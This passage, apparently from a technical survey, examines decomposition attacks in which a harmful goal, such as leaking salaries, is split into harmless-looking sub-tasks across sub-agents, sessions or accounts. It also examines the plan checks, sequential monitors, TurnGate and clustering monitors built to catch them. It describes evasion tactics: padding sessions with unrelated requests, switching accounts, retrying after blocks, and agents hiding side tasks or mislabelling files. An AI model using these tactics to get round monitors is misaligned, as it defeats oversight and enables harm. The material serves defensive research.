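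The saving applies to each model call, not to the whole job. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and a single agent about four times as many. The company accepts this because Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on its internal test of research questions. Part of that gain may come from using more tokens, since token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on a separate browsing test.

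In that system, the lead agent tells each sub-agent its objective, the format of the answer, which tools and sources to use, and where its task ends. Anthropic made these instructions more detailed after sub-agents misread short ones or repeated each other's searches. But detailed instructions can still leave out the reason for the task. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the orchestrator gets the sub-agent's final message but not the tool calls that led to it.

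*When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that delegation tends to help when the parts of a task depend little on each other, while a single agent often does better on tightly connected work. The salary leak would suit delegation, since one sub-agent can fetch the names without knowing anything about the salaries.

### Thirteen arrangements of the same agents

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave forbidden tasks to one agent working alone and to 12 multi-agent arrangements. The arrangements differed in their division of roles, their lines of communication, and how much each agent could see of the others' work. In a star, an orchestrator directs all the other agents. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order. In a mesh, any agent can hand work to any other, with no central coordinator.

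The forbidden tasks came from three existing benchmarks: 100 browser tasks such as phishing and fraud, 160 requests to write malicious code, and 44 desktop tasks. A set of harmless tasks tested whether each arrangement was still useful. The researchers ran everything on GPT-4o and parts of it on five other models.

In the browser star with four specialists, one could only click, another could only fill in fields, and the other two could only scroll or open pages. Each call to a specialist started a fresh context whose only user message was the orchestrator's instruction, so the specialist would see the original request only if the orchestrator copied it in. The orchestrators instead broke the objective into single actions, and an instruction to press one button gives a specialist no reason to refuse.

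However, the researchers prompted the orchestrators to give narrow instructions, so the study doesn't show how often an orchestrator would leave out the objective on its own. None of the prompts mentioned safety, so any refusal would have to come from the model's training.

The table gives GPT-4o's results as percentages of tasks. "Partly done" means that the agents took at least one harmful action but didn't finish.

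| Arrangement | Refused at planning | Refused later | Partly done | Completed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Browser** | | | | | |
| One agent | 75.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 92.9 |
| Star, one general executor | 94.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 83.3 |
| Star, two specialists | 40.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 95.2 |
| Star, four specialists | 45.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 97.6 |
| Chain, four specialists | 53.0 | 6.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 95.2 |
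| Mesh, four specialists | 78.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 81.0 |
| **Malicious code** | | | | | |
| One agent | 84.4 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 58.0 |
| Star, four specialists | 25.6 | 31.9 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 48.0 |
| Chain, four specialists | 8.1 | 26.2 | 23.1 | 42.5 | 56.0 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 33.1 | 26.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 | 54.0 |

On the browser tasks, a star with two specialists completed almost four times as many forbidden tasks as the single agent. It also did slightly better on harmless tasks, so a developer who tested only for usefulness would have preferred it.

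The specialists' narrow view explains only part of this. With four specialists, 55 of the 100 browser tasks got past planning, and the specialists refused two of them. But refusals at planning had fallen from 75% to 45%, even though the orchestrator had the full request. Hagag and colleagues suggest that orchestrators split tasks without evaluating whether they are safe. That doesn't explain why the orchestrator with a single general executor refused 94%. Writing a plan for the whole task may make its purpose more obvious than choosing the next click does. Yet an orchestrator that directed one executor a single action at a time still refused 82%, so step size can't be the whole explanation.

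In the star, the code specialists refused about 43% of the tasks that got past planning, probably because a specification for part of a malicious program reveals more than an instruction to click. The chain, whose agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in that order, did worst. Hagag and colleagues think the later agents mistook the harmful request for an ordinary specification.

The desktop results add little because the counts are small. The single agent completed two of the 44 forbidden tasks, the star with four specialists completed four, and the chain completed seven.

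Newer models mostly did not complete the forbidden tasks. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browser tasks in any arrangement and at most 1.2% of the code tasks. By contrast, Qwen3-VL completed 9% of the browser tasks alone and 40% with two specialists. But when GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed plan for a single executor, its refusals at planning fell from 93% to 61%, and the share of tasks partly done rose from 3% to 25%. Its low completion rate does not reflect this change, which matters because even part of a forbidden task can be harmful in a real mailbox or database.

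### Checking the plan before delegation

Suppose the firm's office agent is now an orchestrator with three sub-agents. Somebody asks it to mail a contractor a list of who earns what. The orchestrator fails to refuse and assigns the list of names to one sub-agent, the list of salaries to the second, and the mailing to the third.

A check on the plan covers the user's request and all three intended steps together, before any step runs. It adds one model call and a short delay to each task. The orchestrator has already split the task, so nobody needs to work out which steps belong together.

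Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, offer some evidence that a fuller plan helps. They ran 80 tasks with GPT-5 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen. The orchestrator refused five tasks when it had to delegate at most two steps at a time, and 15 when it delegated the whole task at once. The users' requests were harmless, and the danger came from what the agent encountered, such as a phishing page, or did along the way. The result may therefore not apply when a user asks for something forbidden.

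The check fails when the plan is vague or changes. An orchestrator might write "send the contractor the files he needs", which could describe any ordinary email. Research tasks are harder to check because the lead agent decides on later steps only after reading the first results, so each revision needs another check. A user who splits the task across three separate sessions also evades the check, because each session's plan looks harmless.

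### Checking in each sub-agent

The orchestrator could attach the user's original request to every delegation. The mail sub-agent would then know that the folder is meant to show a contractor what each person earns, and could refuse. The other two sub-agents could also refuse, and a single refusal might be enough to stop the leak.

A short request adds few tokens, but more chances to refuse also mean more wrong refusals. If each sub-agent wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless tasks, and the errors are independent, then a harmless task given to ten sub-agents has about a 4.9% chance of being refused by at least one. The orchestrator would also need a rule for handling refusals. A refusal achieves little if the orchestrator can reword the instruction or try another sub-agent.

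Developers often use smaller, cheaper models as sub-agents, which weakens this check. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with a strong orchestrator and weaker sub-agents, and measured how often misleading material deceived the system. The error rates were within 1.1 and 7.8 percentage points of the weaker model's own. The experiment didn't test refusals, but a small model that misreads a document may also misjudge a request.

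### A separate checker for every delegation and result

Here the firm adds a checker outside the team and sends it a copy of each instruction and answer. After two delegations, the checker has seen one file of names and one of salaries, both listed by staff number. When the third instruction names an outside address, the checker can still stop the mail.

The checker also needs the original request. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on its own but carried out as a sub-agent. The model did something harmful in 12 of them when given the original instruction again, and in 34 when given the orchestrator's complete list of sub-tasks instead. The researchers also had the model infer the user's intent from that list and the first screenshot, and when they ran the resulting instruction, it did something harmful in 37. Because they selected tasks on which the two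 setups had already differed, the gap is larger than it would be on a random sample. Still, having all the sub-tasks in one context wasn't enough for the model to recover what it could tell from the original wording.

Checking the full record takes far more compute than checking only the messages between agents. Suppose ten sub-agents each read 50,000 tokens, receive 500 tokens of instructions and return 1,500. The messages total 20,000 tokens, while the full record exceeds half a million and brings back the long context that the sub-agents were meant to avoid. But a checker that reads only the messages relies on the sub-agents' summaries. If the second sub-agent reports "budget file saved" without mentioning salaries, the checker has no more information than the orchestrator did. To find the salaries, it would have to open the file or read that sub-agent's tool calls, as a monitor that reads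 a whole session would.

This kind of checker can also act too late. If it reviews messages while the agents keep working, the mail may go out before the checker decides. If every delegation waits for approval, the sub-agents lose some of the speed they gain from working in parallel. Hagag and colleagues tested no separate monitors, so their results don't show how much one would help.

### Checking where the results come together

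The last place to check is where the parts are assembled, which in the salary case is the mail with its two attachments. A checker there can open both files, notice the shared column of staff numbers, and find that joining the tables matches names to salaries, without knowing who wrote the files or why. One check per outgoing mail takes little work compared with reading every message, although opening and joining large files takes time.

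Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, tested assembly checks on harmful programs whose parts came from several agents. They first set a limit on what a check of single parts can do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between harmless parts and attack parts as the monitor sees them, meaning the largest possible difference in how often the two kinds show any given feature. Then for every such monitor

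$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \varepsilon,$$

where TPR is the share of attack parts that it flags and FPR is the share of harmless parts. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.02, a monitor that flags 0.5% of harmless parts can flag at most 2.5% of attack parts, however good the model behind it is.

In the experiments, step-by-step checks stayed near chance once the parts looked ordinary. A monitor that read the assembled output reached a mean AUROC of 0.874, even though it was trained only on harmless examples. This means it would score a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless output about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

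That monitor scores outputs but doesn't block them. It looks for code structure, so it did worse than chance on a harmful instruction in plain language (0.406). It also nearly always ranked harmless programs as more suspicious than the attack when they used the same software libraries (0.090), so a software firm couldn't use it as it stands.

Collecting the parts wasn't enough either. A monitor that had all the parts but didn't know how the attacker had encoded the program blocked none of 50 attacks, while one that knew the type of encoding blocked all 50. Hu and Wang therefore call the second version an upper limit, not a deployable defence. The office checker faces a smaller version of the same problem, since the two attachments are ordinary tables until it joins them by staff number. If the names go out on Tuesday and the salaries on Thursday, the contractor joins them on its own computer,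 where the firm has no checker.

### What it costs to share the task

When sub-agents are given the full task to widen their narrow view, it matters whether they receive only the user's request or the full history. The request may be one sentence, while the history can contain salary files, other people's mail and text from websites. If every sub-agent gets the full history, the one that reads suppliers' invoices also has the payroll, and a prompt injection in an invoice could get those figures sent out, whereas a sub-agent with an isolated context would have no salaries to send.

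Existing agents often don't separate trusted data from untrusted data. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used open-source agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* and found that all four put both kinds into a shared context. The paper compares this to an operating system that doesn't keep its programs' memory separate.

Sharing the history doesn't reliably bring refusals back, either. Hagag and colleagues let all agents see each other's actions and reasoning in the star and in the mesh. Across the three kinds of task, only one of the six comparisons with GPT-4o showed a consistent improvement. On browser tasks in the star, the share of forbidden tasks completed went from 31% to 33%. With Llama 70B, an older open-weight model, it rose from 35% to 45%. The extra information can help an agent carry out a harmful task as well as notice the harm.

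The mesh did better on browser tasks with GPT-4o, possibly because each agent could see the goal. With shared memory, it completed 8% of the forbidden tasks and 97.6% of the harmless ones, making it about as useful as the star with four specialists and much safer. With Llama 70B, the mesh was safer than the star only with shared memory, when it completed 34% of the forbidden tasks and the star completed 45%. Without shared memory, the mesh completed 36% and the star 35%. Neither Hagag and colleagues' star nor Ding and colleagues' test with the 43 tasks gave a sub-agent both its narrow instruction and the original request, so neither shows whether attaching the request works.

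Attaching only the request seems like the better option, though this still needs to be tested. "Mail the contractor a list of who earns what" contains no salaries and no text from a stranger, yet it gives the mail sub-agent a reason to refuse. Some requests do contain private details or a pasted email, which the orchestrator would have to remove while keeping the purpose clear. Labels on the data could keep the salaries away from the mail tool even if every agent failed to notice the problem.

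A separate checker needs to see more of the record than any sub-agent does, so it will read more planted instructions. The firm can limit the damage by giving the checker no tools and only two answers, allow or stop. A planted instruction might still get it to allow an email, but couldn't make it send one.

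## A monitor that reads the whole session

A monitor outside the agent can work without reading everything the agent does. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) gave their monitor only the user's requests and report a defence success rate of 93%. Later tests confirm that such a monitor catches most split tasks in their collection, but also show that it interrupts many harmless sessions and often flags harmful ones well before any harm has happened.

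### How the sequential monitor works

A sequential monitor is a second language model that runs alongside the agent and takes no part in the work. For every new request in a session, the system does three things:

1. It adds the request to a list of all the earlier ones.
2. It gives the monitor the whole list, and the monitor estimates how likely it is that the requests together serve a harmful goal.
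3. If the estimate is above a threshold, it stops the session. Otherwise the agent carries out the request.

If $q_1, \dots, q_i$ are the requests so far, the monitor $M$ computes

$$\hat p_i = M(q_1, \dots, q_i),$$

and the session ends at the first $i$ for which $\hat p_i$ exceeds the threshold $\theta$. A request-level check only ever computes $C(q_i)$. The set over which a monitor adds up evidence is its accumulation unit, which here is one session.

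If someone asks the office agent for all three parts of the salary leak in one session, the list describes the whole leak once it includes the third request. The monitor can then stop the session before the mail goes out.

The monitor can work this out from the requests alone because the first two show what is in the folder. If the user had put the salary file there by hand, the list would not have mentioned salaries.

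Yueh-Han and colleagues tried several sets of instructions for the monitor, and Pramod and colleagues later reused those instructions. One set contains only a question about the joint purpose of the requests, another adds a list of harm categories, and others include worked examples. In the most elaborate version, the monitor lists up to five goals the user might have, gives each a probability of harm, and reports the highest.

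### The 93% and the harmless sessions

To test the monitor, Yueh-Han and colleagues built DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking parts. Without a monitor, the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The best lightweight monitor had a defense success rate of 93%, higher than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. Part of the saving presumably comes from how little the monitor has to read. In the version of the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they repeat the 93% figure and call defending against these attacks "surprisingly easy".

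Pramod and colleagues ran nine of the original instruction sets on newer models. With five of them, Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, caught 92.7–94.9% of the split agent tasks while flagging no more than 10% of harmless sessions. With the other four, which included worked examples, it gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless sessions, so no threshold could bring false alarms within that limit.

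The catch rate therefore holds up, at least on these tasks. But 10% is a very generous limit. If split tasks are as rare among sessions as they were among requests in the earlier example, only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Pramod and colleagues chose 10% because most of their monitors couldn't operate at a much stricter limit. They had three main monitors and two kinds of attack, and on Gemma 4, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold at a limit of 2%.

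One reason may be that a monitor that decides again after each message has many chances to be wrong, as does a team of sub-agents that can each refuse. The monitor's errors add up more slowly because each decision is based on nearly the same text as the last, but a false positive rate that seems tolerable for single requests can still be too high for whole sessions.

### Padding the session with unrelated requests

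An attacker can hide the parts of a split task among unrelated requests, and published results disagree on how much this weakens a monitor. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, an earlier study of 50 agent tasks, found that monitors could judge intent with up to 86% accuracy, but that adding unrelated sub-tasks drastically reduced their accuracy. Neither basic changes to the instructions nor combining several monitors reliably helped, and more capable models weren't necessarily better at monitoring. Yueh-Han and colleagues, by contrast, report that their monitor stays robust even when an attacker mixes in large numbers of random tasks and searches automatically for weaknesses.

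Pramod and colleagues' results fit the more optimistic finding, but their test is mild. They inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with probability one half, so the median task, which has seven parts, gets three extra requests on average. Catch rates on Gemma 4 fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. An attacker could add 200 requests instead of three, and a monitor that rereads the whole list every time would have more to process with each one.

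### The harm window

According to Pramod and colleagues, DecomposedHarm credits any flag at or before the sub-task that makes the goal achievable. A monitor that stopped every harmful session at the first request would receive full credit on those sessions. Their own benchmark therefore also measures when the monitor raises the flag.

The dataset consists of about 6,200 transcripts. The split tasks come from DecomposedHarm, with 582 harmful and 583 harmless sets of requests, plus a second version of the harmful ones with unrelated requests mixed in. In another 1,644 transcripts, the agent starts on a harmful task and then refuses. The remaining 2,828 contain a prompt injection. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies to the split tasks and invented the tool results. Of the 17 monitor configurations the researchers compared, 14 were general-purpose models with written instructions and three were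 guard models.

Each harmful transcript has three labelled points, all in the agent's own messages:

- The evidence onset $E$ is the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful in itself.
- The goal onset $O$ is the first message in which it commits to the overall goal.
- The execution onset $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the first tool call at or after $O$, which normally achieves the goal.

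The harm window is the stretch from $E$ to $O_{\text{exec}}$, and a monitor earns credit only if its first flag falls inside it. One of the transcripts has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71, and ends with the theft of a company's financial data:

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts a fake message from the IT department | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending it to staff ($E$) | In time |
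| 32 | Sends it | In time |
| 41–44 | Collects passwords from the replies | In time |
| 51 | Logs in as an employee | In time |
| 67 | Commits to mailing the data to an outsider ($O$) | In time |
| 68 | Makes the call that sends it ($O_{\text{exec}}$) | In time |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

The window runs from message 25 to message 68. At 44 messages, it is unusually long; the median is 10 for split tasks and two for prompt injections. A flag counts as "in time" if the monitor could still have prevented the final theft. A flag at message 67 therefore earns as much credit as one at message 25, even though by message 67 the attacker has the passwords and somebody has used them.

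### Early far more often than late

The next table shows results for five monitors running on Gemma 4. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC in Hu and Wang's experiments and ignores timing. The last four columns show when the first flag came, as percentages of harmful split tasks. The researchers set each threshold beforehand on a separate set of harmless sessions, aiming for a false positive rate of 10%. The actual rates were between 8% and 13%.

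| What the monitor reads, and what it judges | AUC, split tasks | AUC, injection | In time | Early | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message; the action | 0.904 | 0.921 | 33.4 | 43.5 | 1.4 | 21.6 |
| Requests and tool results; the joint purpose | 0.945 | 0.511 | 2.6 | 90.6 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Full history; the joint purpose | 0.960 | 0.521 | 3.8 | 88.8 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Full history; the latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 | 21.4 | 74.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
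| Quotations from the history; how suspicious the agent is | 0.953 | 0.990 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 1.9 | 8.3 |

The monitor in the second row uses Yueh-Han and colleagues' plain instructions. It has the worst timing in the table, yet it flagged 93.2% of the split tasks before or during the harm window. That is very close to the original 93%, although the models and scoring differ. When these monitors flag outside the window, they nearly always flag too early.

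Pramod and colleagues count an early flag as a failure because it interrupts the agent before there is any harm to act on. Of the 21 early flags they examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the fake message or looking for someone's credentials. In two cases the label itself came slightly late, and only one flag had no basis. If a session really is harmful, stopping it during preparation is better than waiting. Flagging preparation also interrupts people whose harmless sessions start the same way, but the false positive rate already includes those sessions.

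Timing matters more when a person reviews the flag. A reviewer who gets it at message 14 sees an unsent fake IT message, which could just as well be part of a company's security training. At message 51, the reviewer sees an agent logging in with passwords it took from the replies.

Some flags also count as early only because of how the monitor is scored. A monitor that judges the user's requests may flag the request that leads to the first harmful act. That request comes just before the agent's answer, so the flag falls just before the window opens. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the share flagged in time rose from 3.8% to 16.1% for the monitor that reads the full history and judges the joint purpose.

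Their main results use the threshold that worked best on the test sessions, which a service couldn't know in advance. These results look better than those in the table, with 49.5% caught in time by the monitor that reads quotations and 43.3% by the one that judges actions with the full history.

Refusals caused more trouble. The researchers cut harmful transcripts at the evidence onset and had the agent refuse to go on. The monitor that judges the joint purpose from the full history still flagged 82–99% of these sessions on the nine models where it had a usable threshold. It typically gave the refusal 8 or 9 out of 10 for suspicion, apparently because declining to help with fraud confirms that the requests look like fraud. Monitors that judge actions almost never flagged the refusal, but on most models they had already flagged 28–48% of the sessions before it. The flags aren't unfair to the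 users, who did ask for something forbidden, but they take up reviewers' time on sessions where the agent has already stopped.

Claude Opus 5 chose the message that marks the evidence onset in each split task. When GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the transcripts again, it picked the same message in 27, so the boundary between early and timely flags is imprecise. Gemma 4 also had access to the attacker's goal when it wrote the agent's replies, which could have left clues for the monitors. To test this, the researchers had it rewrite 50 transcripts without access to the goal, and one monitor flagged 40 of the rewritten transcripts, compared with 42 of the originals.

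### What to show the monitor

A monitor that reads only the agent's latest message reached a surprisingly high AUC of 0.904. But in these transcripts the agent eventually takes steps like logging in with stolen passwords, which look harmful even without the earlier messages. The salary leak contains no such step. Tasks like those in DecompBench, where guard models found nearly every part harmless, should be much harder for this monitor.

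Showing the monitor the full history raised the AUC on all nine models that ran both versions, by 0.033 to 0.089. It also costs more, because the monitor reads the early messages again at every decision. With $N$ messages of $\ell$ tokens each and a decision after every message, it reads

$$\ell + 2\ell + \dots + N\ell = \frac{\ell N(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens, compared with $N\ell$ for a monitor that reads each message once. For 30 messages of 300 tokens, that is 139,500 tokens instead of 9,000. Deciding only after the agent's own messages reduces the difference, and so does a small model. Qwen3.5 2B, a very small one, still reached 0.941 on split tasks with the full history.

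What the monitor judges also matters. On split tasks, judging the agent's latest action gave a slightly lower AUC than judging the joint purpose. On prompt injections, judging the purpose was hardly better than guessing. Every injection transcript contains the planted instruction, even when the agent ignores it, so a monitor that reacts to harmful text flags the transcript either way. A service that faces both kinds of attack would do better with a monitor that has the full history but judges the latest action.

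Extracting quotations takes two model calls per decision. The first copies out at least five passages from the history that bear on whether the agent is acting suspiciously. The second gives the score, using only those passages and the user's first message. On Gemma 4, this monitor had the best timing in the table. On Qwen3.6 27B, the threshold fixed beforehand was so strict that the monitor flagged only 1.3% of harmless sessions and missed 45.8% of the harmful ones. Quotations may help, but two models are limited evidence, and their results differ.

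Replacing quotations with a summary worked badly in two experiments. Pramod and colleagues built a monitor in which one model call reads and summarises the untrusted material and a second call decides. On Gemma 4, about a quarter of harmless sessions got the highest possible score. A follow-up test traced most of this to the summary, which made the second call more likely to find harm. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a small model summarise conversations for two guard models. Llama Guard missed 99.0% of harmful conversations with the summary, compared with 99.8% without it, and Qwen Guard did slightly worse with the summary. A summary can exaggerate the suspicious parts or omit the detail that matters, whereas a quotation keeps the original words.

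A monitor can also keep a running record instead of rereading everything. *THRD* (2026), a defence for chat models, uses separate components to analyse the history, evaluate the model's answer and decide what to do. The evaluation of one answer raises the risk score for the next turn. This avoids holding back each answer for a check, but it assumes that a single answer rarely does the full damage. That assumption may be reasonable for a long conversation that escalates gradually, but the office agent would have sent the mail before the score went up.

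A running score has another weakness if it only adds up how suspicious each request looks. In the salary leak, every request would add close to nothing, so the total would stay low. To catch the leak, the record has to contain facts, such as "names by staff number, saved" and "salaries by staff number, saved", which the monitor can combine when an outside address turns up.

Some evidence supports keeping a record of how suspicion builds up. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, and the only monitor that caught it tracked how suspicion accumulated.

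An agent writes part of its own record, so it can distort it. It can describe the salary file as "budget data", for example, but a judge that opens the file will find the salaries. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compared a judge that reads what an agent did with one that inspects what the agent changed, and found that they fail in different cases. It recommends combining the verdicts of two separate judges, because a single judge with both kinds of evidence does worse. Once that judge has an account of what happened, it stops inspecting the changes.

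### TurnGate: checking the answer before it goes out

The sequential monitor decides before the model answers, but the harm a request does can depend on the answer. A series of technical questions may be harmless if the model explains only general principles, but dangerous if it fills in the details. Shen and colleagues therefore built TurnGate, a monitor that reads the conversation so far, the new request and the model's draft answer, then passes or blocks the draft before the user gets it.

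Let $x_t$ stand for all of this at turn $t$, including the draft, and let $h$ again be the forbidden goal. Shen and colleagues define $\text{Suff}(x_t, h)$ as 1 if the information in $x_t$ is enough for a capable person to achieve $h$, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn is the first one at which it is enough:

$$c = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(x_t, h) = 1\}.$$

An ideal monitor would pass every answer before turn $c$ and block the one at $c$. If the conversation never reaches that point, the monitor would block nothing. In use, TurnGate isn't given $h$, so it has to learn from examples what the last missing piece tends to look like.

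Shen and colleagues created 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. In the harmful ones, an automated attacker chose each question based on the previous answers, and a model judged when the information had become sufficient. The harmless conversations use much of the same technical vocabulary, so a monitor can't rely on alarming words alone. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the labelled turns, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded it for blocking at the closure turn and penalized it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

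The table gives results on conversations that weren't part of the training, in percent. Everything after the second column refers to harmful conversations.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Blocked at closure | Blocked earlier | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |
| Sequential monitor with GPT-5.2 | 64.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Sequential monitor with Qwen3-4B | 89.8 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 83.1 |
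| GPT-5.2 with history and draft answer, no training | 82.6 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 78.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |

The sequential monitor does far worse here than on DecomposedHarm. Even with GPT-5.2, it misses two fifths of the harmful conversations and interrupts more than a third of the harmless ones. Shen and colleagues reimplemented it with a fixed threshold of 0.5, and another threshold would have changed the balance between these two errors. But the harmless conversations in this test were also much more similar to the harmful ones than in DecomposedHarm. How easy it is to spot a split task seems to depend heavily on what else people use the service for.

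TurnGate is better at finding harmful conversations, though it's not clear how much of that comes from reading the answers. The untrained GPT-5.2 monitor also reads them, and missed nearly twice as many harmful conversations as the sequential monitor with the same model, but interrupted about half as many harmless ones. Training made a large difference. Qwen3-4B missed 37.9% of harmful conversations after learning from the labelled turns and 17.7% after reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues didn't train a version that reads only the requests, which would have isolated the effect of the answers.

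The training also carries over only partly to other subjects. TurnGate missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations when it was trained only on chemistry, compared with 20.8% when it was trained on cybersecurity.

A persistent attacker gets through more often. In a live test, the attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block and try another route. The attacker succeeded in 26% of cases after one round of attempts and in just under 68% after five. TurnGate's input contains only the conversation that led to the current answer, so earlier blocks on other routes don't affect its decision. A provider could record those blocks and treat repeated attempts as evidence against the user.

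The closure turn also depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who starts with half the information needs fewer answers, so the real closure turn may come before the labeled one. This is one reason to tolerate early blocks.

Shen and colleagues tested TurnGate only on chat answers. For the office agent, the equivalent of a draft answer is a tool call it has prepared but not yet made. In the salary leak, the firm can delete the two files while they're still in the workspace, so only the call that sends the mail has to wait for a check.

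### The parts have to reach the same monitor

In DecompBench, a sequential monitor for each session would get a list with a single request on it, which makes it a request-level check. Reading the answers or the agent's actions doesn't change this. Let $S$ be the set of requests that reach one monitor. The monitor can identify the whole task from them only if

$$S \models h,$$

or if $S$ comes close enough to $h$ for it to guess the rest.

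With sub-agents, the firm can meet this condition because it runs the whole system. Pramod and colleagues point out that the firm can merge the records of all its agents chronologically, so that a monitor can read them like a single session. The orchestrator's record is the obvious place to start. If some agents belong to another company, the firm sees only the messages they exchange with its own agents.

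A provider can also carry the list over from one session to the next, which makes the account the accumulation unit. The three requests of the salary leak would then appear in the same list even if the user opened a new session for each. But the list would also contain months of unrelated work, which has much the same effect as an attacker's padding, and rereading all of it at every request would take a lot of computation. A user with three accounts would still get past the monitor unless the provider first linked the requests, which is the problem Brown and colleagues address.

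## Monitors that search for one task across many accounts

An account's history soon fills up with unrelated requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) kept only the most suspicious requests, which made the history short enough for a model to read. But that defence works only if the provider knows which requests came from the same person. Two systems from 2026 instead search all users' traffic for requests that may serve one task.

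### One buffer per user

The 2025 benchmark, like DecompBench, uses only questions that a well-guarded model refuses and a weak model can't answer. Of 4,800 generated candidates, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions passed every filter. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused most of them. When a weaker model split the questions and combined GPT-5's answers to the parts, the figure rose to 50.6%. The questions are multiple choice, so guesses account for part of the 50.6%.

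Llama Guard 3, judging one request at a time, did poorly on the pieces of a split task. Its AUC was 0.60, and 0.76 after training on examples of this attack. The researchers then had a classifier read a user's most recent requests, up to about 100. This worked when half of the requests were harmful, but an attacker could send enough harmless requests that the harmful ones were no longer among those the classifier read.

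So they kept a buffer of the 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores, however old, from a history of up to 400. With Llama 3 70B reading the buffer, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users, but with the smaller Llama Guard model it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Mixing in harmless requests still increased false positives for every classifier they tried.

Selecting a few requests saves computation, and it may also help the model that reads them. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested a Claude model that received the full log of all sessions in a single call. Its recall fell by roughly half from a first collection of attacks to a second in which no single session revealed the attack, although both logs fitted easily into its context. A version that passed on only the 50 highest-ranked fragments had no comparable drop. The result is preliminary,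 because each collection has only 54 scenarios and one person at a security company built and tested everything.

In the 2025 paper, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade the buffer by switching accounts, but argue that new accounts take money and effort to get and that the switching can look unusual. They also suggest that providers check identities or payment details more strictly. None of this helps once the attacker has the accounts, because the provider can then examine only the content of the requests.

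### Comparing requests by meaning

To search millions of requests by content, a program needs a quick way to tell how similar two texts are. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and the model's training makes texts with similar meanings produce similar lists. Each list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow. If all the arrows have length one, the similarity of two texts $a$ and $b$ is their inner product:

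$$\langle a, b \rangle = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_d b_d,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each list. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. With just two entries, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ have a similarity of 0.96, while $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

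Clustering groups vectors that lie close together. The average of a group is its centroid, and a program can compare a new text with a few centroids instead of with every earlier text.

In the salary leak, an ordinary embedding would probably place the request for names close to the request for salaries, because both ask for staff records listed by staff number. It would place the request to mail the folder among other requests about mail. The first two requests would also share a cluster with those of every colleague who has exported staff records for some routine reason. An ordinary embedding can therefore separate the parts of one task and also group people who have nothing to do with each other. The two 2026 systems handle this problem very differently.

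### How Brown and colleagues' monitor works

Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor, published in May, leaves the final judgment to a language model and uses clustering only to decide what that model reads. For each new request, the system goes through five steps:

1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score $s_t$ between 0 and 1.
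2. An embedding model turns the conversation so far into a vector $e_t$.
3. The system finds the cluster whose centroid is most similar to $e_t$. If the similarity is below a threshold, it opens a new cluster. Otherwise it adds the conversation to that cluster and updates the centroid.
4. It stores the conversation and its score in the cluster's buffer, drops exact duplicates, and keeps the most suspicious entries at the top.
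5. If the request itself scores high enough, or the cluster has built up enough evidence, a second language model reads the request together with the top entries and allows or refuses it. If neither applies, the request goes through.

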